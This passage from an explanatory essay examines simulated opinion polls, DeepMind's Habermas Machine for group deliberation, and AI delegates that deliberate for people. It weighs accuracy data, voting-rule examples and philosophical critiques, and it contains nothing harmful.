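In general, if s is the real share of supporters, a is the accuracy on supporters and b is the accuracy on opponents, then

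reported support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

When a and b are equal and above one half, the errors pull the result towards 50% but never past it. When a and b differ, the result can cross 50%, and readers cannot tell from the overall accuracy whether it has.

Simulating more people makes this worse. With 1,000 simulated residents, the second predictor will still show a majority in favour about one time in twelve, by luck, but with 10,000 it almost never will. The extra respondents reduce the random variation around 47.8%, so the ministry becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A real poll also has errors that a larger sample doesn't remove, but each new respondent brings some information that the pollster didn't have. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) argues that extra simulated respondents don't, because they are only more draws from the same model.

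In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight researchers Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, which reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

The ministry could correct the result if it knew how often the predictor was right about each side. Solving the formula for s gives

s = (reported support + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = (0.478 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.54

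But if the ministry knows only that the predictor is about 85% accurate overall and uses 0.85 for both sides, it gets 46.9%, which is further from the truth than before. To learn the two rates for this rule, it has to ask some supporters and some opponents.

Pew's question about abortion shows how the same average error can have very different consequences:

| When abortion should be legal | Real adults | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
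|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |

An official who chose between the two models by average error would have chosen GPT, which reversed the majority view on abortion. GPT's gaps average 10 points over the four answers, slightly less than Claude's 10.5. Among real adults, 60% want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, but GPT's figure is 48%, while Claude's is 62%.

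### The 2026 midterms

Elections can test simulated polls against results that could not have been in the model's training data. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, simulated voters in 14 competitive US Senate races and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 vote. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas and used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. After the election, it compared the preliminary results with its forecasts and with the average of real polls as of the day the forecasts were fixed.

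| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the Democrat and the Republican. The "typical error" is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. The squared error splits into a shared lean and the scatter around it. Removing the lean leaves about 6.0 points of scatter for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). Nobody knew the lean beforehand, but a fair part of the simulation's disadvantage came from a single error repeated in state after state.

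Polls of real people also erred in 2026. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) finds that they captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Even the final averages understated it. In a provisional count, Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) finds that polls underestimated the Democrat in all 12 contested Senate races it examined, by 4.75 points on average and by nine points in Georgia, North Carolina and Texas.

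Verasight's result modestly favors the polls, but one race out of 14 is too little evidence to say much about picking winners. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It set its forecasts before the election, which limits how much that interest could have affected the result, but it tested only its own simulation, and Aaru or another competitor might have done better. The simulation also relied on real respondents, because Verasight had adjusted its population table to match the 2024 results and Pew's figures for party identification, which come from asking people.

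The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. They usually got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate such differences. How answers were recorded may explain part of this contrast. If 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, recording the most likely answer for everyone turns this into 0% and 100%. Adding up the probabilities from a cautious model might instead give 45% and 55%.

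According to FiftyPlusOne, the academic study *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared language models' daily answers with high-quality polls during the 2024 presidential campaign, and every model overestimated how favourably people saw Kamala Harris. Verasight's simulation leaned towards the Republicans two years later, so a pollster can't fix the problem by always adding a few points to the same party.

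An election is also close to the best case for the method, because reporters and pollsters write about the candidates for months and the voters have voted before. In the digital-twin tests by Morris and colleagues, a simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or more obscure questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. A question about one town's rule on Sunday driving would be obscure, and the town has no other polls on the rule that could reveal an error.

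### Better scores and worse polls

Some results are more favourable to simulation. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports tests of the company's digital twins against more than 40 published surveys. The company claims an average error of 3.3 points on its core surveys of behaviour, on topics like shopping, sports, health and finance. But more than half of all the surveys had an error of 5 points or more. StatSocial sells these twins and Verasight sells human surveys, so neither is neutral.

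Habits may plausibly be easier to predict than opinions, since a person's income is a good guide to whether she owns shares, but the evidence in Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) is mixed. Both models came within five points on how many people have a retirement account. But Pew's twins did badly on sleep, which is also behaviour, predicting that 69% of adults sleep five or six hours a night when the real figure was 39%.

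Supporters of the method also expect it to improve once the simulated people can follow the news. Harvard's Ash Center has published a proposal in which each agent, before answering, reads the same kinds of news and social media as the people it represents. In principle, this would address the problem of old training data. But when Morris and colleagues fed live news to their simulation, it didn't help, and neither did using newer models or combining several. Another design may work better than the ones they tested.

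Real polls have been getting harder to conduct because few people now answer the phone to a pollster, and this is the best argument for looking at alternatives. *All polls are models now*, published on Morris's website in September 2026, describes how falling response rates have pushed nearly every pollster towards heavier statistical adjustment. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, the pollster may count each young man's response twice. This amounts to predicting that the young men who didn't respond would have answered like those who did. When hardly anybody responds, a conventional poll also consists largely of predictions about people who didn't take part.

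Bots make the problem worse because customers who pay for human opinions can unknowingly get simulated ones. In an example from Pew Research Center, someone creates five AI accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day for a dollar per survey, and earns about $30,000 a month. Pew's own panel avoids this by selecting members at random and giving each a single account and fewer than two surveys a month, but many cheaper polls let anyone sign up.

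So asking people and modelling them differ less than it first seems. But the double-counted young men in a real poll did answer, and if they all hate the Sunday rule, the adjustment will give their objection more weight. A simulation contains no answers from people that could contradict the model.

### Who buys simulated opinion

Aaru's customers include companies testing new products and film studios that want to know what audiences prefer, according to Heartland Forward. FiftyPlusOne says Semafor reported in 2024 on the firm's election work, which used AI agents in place of human respondents. In February 2026 the company Simile raised $100 million to build systems that predict human behaviour. The next month, the survey company Qualtrics began letting clients combine simulated and human respondents on one platform.

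A film studio or a campaign that tries out a slogan this way mostly risks its own money, and it learns fairly soon whether the forecast was accurate. The same is true of a pollster who uses simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a real survey. *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026), a blog post that otherwise agrees with Weatherby and Recht, recommends this use. Real respondents then answer the improved questions, so the simulation is used only as advice.

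Heartland Forward used its simulation to urge states, employers and the federal government to act, telling them that the public was ready. Governments were the audience for simulated opinion here rather than its buyers. An official who read the press release quickly could have believed that thousands of Americans had given their views. The release says Aaru used "simulation-based polling" that involved "surveying general-population adults". The first phrase is accurate, though few readers would know what it means, and the second suggests interviews that never took place.

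Survey researchers haven't settled on rules for simulated polls. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), acknowledges that existing standards do not fully address the problems AI raises. Its framework for judging uses of AI covers every point where a survey can go wrong and the protection of participants. That protection is hard to apply to a simulation, which has no participants, though the people whose data went into the model may have an interest in how others use it.

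Pew experiments with simulated respondents but doesn't report their answers as public opinion. FiftyPlusOne also excludes surveys that mix real and simulated respondents. It argues that averaging polls works because different firms make partly different mistakes, whereas simulations probably share their mistakes because they tend to rely on similar text and models.

### Public opinion without a public

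Nearly all of these problems concern accuracy, and a better model could remove them. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but says that asking real people about their views is still a core philosophical point of polling. Weatherby and Recht object on similar grounds. Their central point, as Echo Group's *Public Opinion Requires the Public* (2026) summarises it, is that it is wrong to present a result as what the public thinks if no people were involved.

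Someone who sells simulations could reply that the problem is only the label. A weather forecast doesn't measure tomorrow's temperature, and nobody minds, because it is called a forecast. Axios could have written that, according to a computer model, a majority of people would probably say they trust their doctors. That would have been honest and, if the model were good, useful.

Honest labelling would deal with much of what went wrong in March. But predicting opinions differs from forecasting the weather, because people don't always have an opinion to predict. When a pollster asks about cars on Sundays, some residents think about the subject for the first time, and a few say that the question is badly put or that they don't know. In Pew's January survey, 17% of adults weren't sure whether the United States should send ground troops to Venezuela, while none of the twins in either model were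 unsure.

FiftyPlusOne offers a more political version of the objection. It cites the political scientist Sidney Verba, who thought that polls come close to a democratic ideal because they give everyone an equal chance to participate. That can seem overstated for a phone poll about maternity leave. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so each has a tiny chance of being one of the 1,001 people in a particular poll, and hardly anyone would notice if the calls stopped. Neither a poll nor the ministry's consultation would give anyone a veto.

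Still, the few people who are called can say something nobody expected, and the result has to include it. A good random sample also doesn't favor those with the most money or the loudest voices. A panelist's digital twin can't report an unexpected view on her behalf, because its answer comes from what others already knew about her. If she has changed her mind since her last survey, the twin will still give her old answer.

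Even a perfect forecast might leave something out, as in Isaac Asimov's story about an election with a single voter. But a forecast can't stay accurate for long unless someone keeps asking real people, because the models learn about public opinion largely from polls and articles about polls. FiftyPlusOne worries about a loop in which simulations draw on polls and later polls draw on simulations, until actual opinion gets lost. Future models may learn from the Axios story, for example, and one that did could report that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses partly because an earlier model reported it. Only a survey of real people could show whether that was still true.

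## The Habermas Machine

A silicon sample replaces people's answers with predictions. A model can also predict people's answers to choose which proposals to show them, then let them judge the proposals themselves. Google DeepMind built a system that works this way to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine and report tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

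The Habermas Machine's developers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who died in 2026. They understood him to argue that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who hears each person in private and then suggests a text that everyone might accept.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five residents are considering whether the town should close its centre to cars on Sundays. Each has five minutes to privately write a paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons. They never talk to each other.

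A language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts 16 group statements. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

A smaller model then predicts how much each resident would agree with each draft. This personalised reward model takes the resident's own paragraph and the draft as input, so the same draft can score high for one resident and low for another. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements from earlier participants' real rankings. Sorting each resident's scores produces a predicted ranking, and a voting rule picks the winning draft from the five rankings.

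The system repeats this simulated election to get several winning drafts before showing any to the residents. The residents rate how strongly they agree with each draft and rank them. The same voting rule, applied to these real rankings, picks the initial group statement. Each resident then writes a private criticism of it. The models use the criticisms, the original opinions and the initial statement to produce revised drafts, which the residents also rank. Finally, the residents choose between the initial winner and the revised winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism.

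### Counting the predicted votes

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the statements two at a time. Imagine that there are only three drafts. Draft A would close the centre every Sunday, B would close it for a three-month trial with exemptions for deliveries, and C would keep it open and improve the buses. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Resident | Predicted ranking |
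|---|---|
| Dev | A, B, C |
| Ella | A, B, C |
| Farid | B, C, A |
| Grace | B, C, A |
| Hugh | C, B, A |

B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by four to one. A statement that beats every other one always wins under the Schulze method, so the residents would see B.

But suppose the model is wrong about Hugh. He owns a shop and would rather have a permanent rule he can plan for than a trial, so his true ranking is C, A, B. Now A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two, so every statement loses to another.

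The Schulze method deals with circles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. B's chain to A through C has majorities of four and three, so its strength is 3. A beats B directly with a majority of three, so A and B are level. B beats C directly with a strength of 4, while C's chain to B through A has a strength of 3, so B is ahead of C. A and C are level at 3 each. C is out because B is ahead of it, and A and B tie for first place. The tie has to be broken some other way, such as by a random draw.

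With five voters and three statements, a circle always ends in a tie of some kind. In larger groups, the majorities can vary more in size. If seven people prefer A to B by five to two, B to C by five to two, and C to A by four to three, A's chain to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4. A wins because the method in effect disregards the narrowest majority in the circle.

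Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule whose result wouldn't change when near-copies of a statement were added. Suppose three residents favour a trial and two want the centre open. If the model writes two almost identical drafts proposing a trial, the three might split their first choices between them, leaving the more popular trial draft tied with the open centre at two votes each. Under the Schulze method, each trial draft still beats the open centre by three to two. The method is therefore useful when a language model writes 16 drafts on the same subject.

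The example also shows the weakness that Kahng and colleagues found in this family of rules when they studied the food charity. One reversed pair in one predicted ranking turned a tie into a clear win for B. The mistake does less damage here than in a system that acts on the predicted votes, because it only affects which draft the residents read. They can still rank B low and explain why, but they can't vote for a draft they never saw. Hugh's criticism may bring something like that draft back in the next round.

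### Comparisons with human mediators

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the AI, and they preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

That lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who still won more than two rounds in five. Length may explain part of it, since participants tended to like longer texts and the AI's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators'. The AI's statements still got stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI also produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

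Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The last result fits the abstract's claim that people rated the statements as more "unbiased". But these judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

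In three main experiments with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into the revision or because they saw it last. To test whether the criticisms themselves helped, the researchers had 245 new participants write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the system, one that had received the criticisms and one that hadn't. Participants ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher, so the criticisms did contain something useful.

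### Did the groups become less divided?

Participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the discussions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the larger and smaller sides, so a five-person group split three to two scored 20 percentage points, and one split four to one scored 60. Across the three main experiments, agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is the rise you would get if one person joined the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

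To test whether people moved closer together only because they learned what the others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change. This is good evidence that seeing other opinions was not enough, but the groups also skipped the criticism stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reading a group statement from the effect of criticising one.

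The benefit may also come from mediation in general. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that views converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of the discussions and a shift towards the group in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of the discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, while others may just have found that a polished text put their view better than what they had written in five minutes.

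### What happened to minorities

To estimate how much weight the minority's opinions had in a group statement, the researchers used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and those for "no, I disagree", and measured where every opinion and statement fell on it.

People in the minority made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the minority objected to an initial statement that leaned towards the majority, and the revision took their objections into account. These weights are rough, since a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer said they agreed.

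The participants' own positions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. So a minority could get extra room in the text and still lose members. Whether that is fair depends on why they left, which these figures don't show. Hugh gains something if he drops his objection because the revised statement exempts his deliveries, but not if he drops it because a fluent text made him feel outnumbered.

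### A virtual citizens' assembly

Participants in these experiments had signed up through an online platform. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which selects members for citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, in small groups that all discussed the same nine questions. The assembly skipped the expert testimony and fact-finding that usually come before discussion.

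Endorsement of the statements was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Every group had the same questions, so the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine questions. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

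The asylum result might tempt a government, since a minority became a narrow majority after a few minutes of writing and ranking. The 51% reflects the answers of the 200 participants. For everyone else in the country, it is at most a forecast of what they would say after the same exercise, and it comes from an assembly that heard no witnesses on asylum.

### Where the prediction stops

The Habermas Machine predicts how a particular person would rank a statement they have not read, based on a paragraph they have just written. It uses these predictions to choose which drafts to show the group. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, and their rankings determine which one is selected.

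Tessler and colleagues don't say in the main article how often the predicted rankings matched the real ones. The indirect evidence is encouraging. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, reports that when the researchers tested versions of the system with parts missing, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The small reward model also did better than a much larger general-purpose model, mainly because the researchers had trained it on people's rankings for this task. But a predictor only has to be somewhat better than chance to improve a choice among 16 drafts, so these results don't show that it is accurate enough to replace the participants' votes.

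If the ministry dropped those votes, it could collect five paragraphs and publish a statement beginning "We, the residents" that no resident had read. It would lose information, because people preferred the revised statements about two-thirds of the time, and the revisions drew on objections that weren't in the original paragraphs. It also couldn't notice its mistake about Hugh. Even if all five residents would have approved the text if asked, none of them would actually have approved it.

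A resident in the actual procedure can say that she strongly disagrees with a statement, rank it last and explain what is wrong with it. However, a ranking always has a winner, and the last vote is between two versions of the statement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design doesn't allow for a discussion to end without agreement. The agreement ratings would show that a group disliked its winning statement, but they don't stop it from winning. To make this a ratification, the organisers would have to add a vote on whether to adopt the statement at all.

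The participants were also approving a statement on which no law or budget depended. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says the system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if something were at stake. The system relies on people writing what they think. Someone who wanted to keep the centre open could claim to hate every compromise to try to pull the drafts towards his side.

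The predictions may also be worse for some people. The essay mentions those who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. If the model misreads Farid's paragraph, the drafts will suit the other four better, and giving every ranking equal weight won't help him. The proposed remedies, which both require the participants to be present, are to show them the model's predictions so that they can correct them, and to have the model ask them questions when its predictions are uncertain.

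### What Habermas meant

Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people offer each other reasons and are open to being persuaded, from strategic action, in which they only try to get their way. DeepMind's researchers measure the Habermas Machine's success by agreement, but Palomo Hernández argues that they misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. People who argue in good faith have to be open to agreeing, but that doesn't mean the discussion should end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Any decision that people reach remains open to challenge.

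He also objects that the participants give reasons to a machine and not to each other. Grace can't ask Hugh why a trial would be worse for his shop than a permanent rule, and Hugh can't ask her whether she has ever run a shop. Instead, a model calculates which text they will both find acceptable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic to using AI in deliberation but raises similar doubts about the kind of agreement it produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together.

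One of Palomo Hernández's criticisms applies better to a system DeepMind's researchers built in 2022, before the Habermas Machine. He describes a system that adds up everyone's predicted agreement and picks the statement with the highest total, as the 2022 version did. The 2024 system counts rankings instead, partly because adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people and rewards those who exaggerate. His main complaint still applies, because both systems put participants' views into a calculation without requiring them to justify those views to anyone who disagrees.

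Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think it came from a fair process. Their later essay gives the example "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." The five residents might all accept that the buses are poor and that they disagree about cars, which would be useful to know before a vote. This is a fair answer to the objection that the machine needs everyone to think alike. But it makes the approval ratings harder to interpret, because the question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and someone could say yes to an accurate description of a disagreement without changing their view on cars. The residents also still don't exchange reasons with each other.

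Habermas also objected to the use of his name. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post, summarises an article in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in which he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) confirms that the newspaper reported that DeepMind had acted without his approval. A New Yorker article quoted by Simanaitis (2026) says he was "horrified". The researchers may well have expected him to be flattered, but they could easily have asked him. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

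### People who never meet

In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in isolated pods who make policy by corresponding with a machine. He doesn't think this deserves to be called deliberation. He thinks that having to deal with each other's reactions when they disagree face to face teaches people respect and what lies behind the other side's views. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants trusted or respected each other more afterwards. Participants may have found a wording they could all accept without thinking any better of each other.

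Tessler and colleagues accept that participants miss out on body language and the chance to form relationships, but argue that people who write in private feel less pressure to say what the group wants to hear, and that nobody can dominate by talking the most. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that in surveys after the discussions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pushed towards a view, and often said they had learned about other people's opinions. This partly answers Sætra, though people can learn what opponents think without respecting them for it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says that the rounds of criticism encourage people to consider other perspectives, but that this is still "a very controlled form of deliberation".

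Designers who want people to keep talking to each other could give AI a smaller role. The essay cites a Stanford platform where software moderates discussions, which participants rated about as highly as ones with a human moderator. A human facilitator could also edit a first draft from the Habermas Machine and bring it to people meeting in person.

The researchers controlled what people discussed just as tightly. They wrote 175 example questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that in a democracy the people should decide what to discuss, and that nothing should be exempt from debate. He grants that the question-writing isn't strictly part of the machine, and a group could bring its own question. Still, the residents of Haringey also had a question chosen for them, and the court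 objected that it hid the alternatives. Five participants with a badly framed question could at least complain about it in their criticisms, but the models would use the complaint to write a better statement on the same question.

### Writing for approval

Rewarding a model for predicted agreement encourages it to avoid statements that someone might reject. Neither Dev nor Hugh would object to "The town should consider everyone's needs," but the council would learn nothing from it. Tessler and colleagues found that outside judges considered the AI's statements more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that blandness wasn't a serious problem in groups of five. In a later essay, they concede that it might become one in large, varied groups, where fewer definite claims will suit everyone.

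A statement can also win approval by changing people's minds. The researchers tested for one form of this in the virtual assembly by checking whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards a position moved further towards it, which might have meant that the model was passing on a political bias from its training. They found no significant relationship, and a similar check on statements that leaned towards the majority also found nothing significant. These checks counted how many statements leaned each way, so they could miss the effect of a single very persuasive one. The researchers themselves attribute the movement towards the majority to the content of the statements.

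People also change their minds in good discussions, and that doesn't make their later agreement worthless. It matters whether they thought critically about what persuaded them. Sætra worries that participants who regard an AI as neutral will be less critical. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five residents wrongly believe that the council has already cancelled the Sunday buses, the group statement may repeat the error in more polished wording. Tessler and colleagues recommend using the system only as part of a larger process with carefully selected participants, and they note that citizens' assemblies bring in experts to guard against such errors.

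### From five people to a thousand

The case for the system depends less on outperforming a human mediator than on handling more participants. A person can summarise five opinions but not a thousand, which newer language models can read at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* presents this capacity as a possible solution to a problem James Fishkin described, that democratic procedures struggle to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful thought. However, the experiments tested only groups of up to five. With a thousand opinions, it would be hard to check whether the model's statement reflected them or included some that the model had made up.

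The essay suggests working in layers, with a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, and the system would look for common ground within each cluster of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but that gives them less say than voting. If Grace ranks drafts only at her own table, the organisers would be inferring her approval of the final text from her approval of an earlier one, and the exemption for deliveries may have been dropped in between. To keep the feature that distinguishes the Habermas Machine from a simulated poll, they would have to send the final text back to all thousand people.

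*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI delegates deliberate for them.

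## AI delegates that deliberate and vote for a person

In the Habermas Machine, Grace writes an opinion, ranks the drafts and criticises the winner. An AI delegate could do all of this for her while she is at work. She would have a voice in many discussions she has no time to join, but she wouldn't be there to notice when the delegate got her wrong. The group would then receive a view she doesn't hold under her name, whereas a mediator that misreads her shows her worse drafts.

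### What makes a delegate representative

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines when a delegate counts as representing someone. Its Google DeepMind team overlaps with the one that built the Habermas Machine. The team thinks it is too strict to require a clone, meaning a model that would write any given text with the same probability as the person, since a delegate needn't copy spelling mistakes that don't affect the result. Comparing texts is also too lenient, because a criticism slightly milder than the person's may look like a good match but lead to a different revised draft, which the other participants then answer differently, so the gap can grow with each round.

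They compare results instead. Each participant gets a payoff from the final outcome, which is a number for how well it suits her. The delegate represents Grace if the process gives the participants the same payoffs, on average, as it would have given them with Grace there:

E[payoffs | Grace takes part] = E[payoffs | her delegate takes part]

E is the expected value, the average over everything that chance could change, such as which draft the mediator writes. The equation must hold for every procedure in the set the designers have in mind, so a delegate that works with only one of the mediators doesn't qualify.

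A delegate that meets this standard can still say things Grace never would. Suppose the mediator considers only whether each criticism asks for a trial or a permanent rule. Grace wants a trial because she worries about the air near her daughter's school. Her delegate could write that God forbids driving on Sundays, as long as it also asked for a trial. The outcome would be the same, so this would count as perfect representation under the definition, even if Grace is an atheist and would be appalled by that argument.

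Jarrett and colleagues intend some of this freedom, and it makes good sense for style but less sense for reasons. When Grace gives a reason in a discussion, she also tells her neighbours what she is prepared to defend, whether or not her reason changes the result.

Another odd consequence of the definition is that a delegate producing gibberish would pass if the procedure ignores Grace, because the outcome would be the same whatever the delegate wrote. Delegates therefore look best where the people they replace had the least influence.

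### Replacing the critics

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether they could train such delegates, using data from 1,662 discussions mediated by the Habermas Machine. The discussions involved 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. The delegates took over only the task of criticizing the draft. Each one read the question, the person's opinion and the draft, sometimes with further information about the person, and wrote what that person might say about the draft.

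The researchers fine-tuned two language models, one about thirty times larger than the other. They kept 330 discussions with 462 people out of the training data so they could test the models on new people and questions.

In one test case, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances well. The larger one agreed but warned against a tax severe enough to drive people abroad. The participant's real criticism included the words "as I said earlier", so the warning was probably in the opinion that the model had just read, which makes the match less impressive as a prediction.

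The researchers then gave the delegates' criticisms to the mediator and had another model estimate how much the absent people would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell significantly with delegates that had no fine-tuning, but fell little or not at all with fine-tuned ones, even when they replaced the whole group.

Jarrett and colleagues also had a large language model compare the revised statements with those based on the real criticisms. When a delegate replaced only one person, the delegate's quality made little difference. The worst delegates scored 13% below the ceiling, compared with 30% when delegates replaced everybody. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that are far from the rest. So a resident with unusual views may lose little by sending a bad delegate, but only because the mediator would have disregarded her own criticisms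 too.

Nobody asked the participants whether they would have endorsed what the delegates wrote or the resulting statements. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They built their delegates for simulation, so that designers can try out a procedure cheaply before real people use it, and they don't propose replacing people who are accountable for decisions.

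### When the model has to fill the gaps

The delegates in this experiment had at least read a fresh opinion on the question. A delegate that joins discussions on its own will often have much less to go on. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe what happens then with a simple formula. On average,

delegate's position = λ × person's position + (1 − λ) × model's prior

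The prior is what the model assumes about people in general before it learns anything about a particular person. λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the person reveals more, but it never reaches 1 because Chen and colleagues assume that telling a delegate everything would take infinite effort.

Suppose Grace would like the town centre closed on 50 Sundays a year, Hugh would accept 10, and the model's prior is 30. If λ is 0.5 for both, Grace's delegate asks for 40 and Hugh's for 20. These average 30, the same as if Grace and Hugh had spoken for themselves. But if Grace is deciding with Ella, who wants 46, their delegates ask for 40 and 38, which average 39, while the women's own preferences average 48.

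Delegates' errors cancel when the people they represent differ from the prior in opposite directions. When people share an unusual view, the errors all push the decision towards the ordinary view, so a town full of such people would get a policy suited to a more typical town. The incentives can make this worse. In the model, people who agree tell their delegates less because they rely on each other to do the explaining, while people who disagree tell them more because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away.

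Chen and colleagues prove that using delegates never makes a group's decisions fit its members' preferences better overall than direct participation does. One member can still do better with delegates, and the group can be better off once the time saved is counted. Their theory covers two people whose preferences lie on a single scale, and it can't be used to determine how large λ is in a real system.

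### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name where delegates deliberate while their users are away. Each delegate first interviews its user about their views and writes down what seems worth keeping in a document called its memory, which it uses in every later discussion.

The user then decides how often the delegate looks for new discussions. Each time, it reviews the open ones and joins those it judges it has enough memory to take part in. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements for the group's position, and can add its own statement if it thinks something important is missing. The Schulze method determines the winner from all the rankings. The user may not know about any of this at the time. The user can also send the delegate to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.

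Users can edit anything the delegate has produced, ask for a rewrite, or withdraw an opinion, and the platform then recalculates the result. Once a week they get an email about one of the delegate's recent actions, with a link to correct it.

By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Its developers couldn't easily check whether an opinion was faithful to its user, so they measured how much the opinions in a discussion differed. They used cosine similarity, which compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two texts' meanings and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic.

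In the most extreme discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The developers say that almost all of these delegates had a substantial memory of their user, but they count anything over 200 characters, or about two sentences, as substantial. Delegates with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, with a similarity of 0.747.

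This is roughly what Chen and colleagues' formula would predict if λ were low and the prior determined most of the text. The evidence isn't conclusive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose when to have one, perhaps on subjects where they held distinctive views. Two people can also disagree in very similar prose. Still, it's hard to believe that 36 people would independently have begun with those four words.

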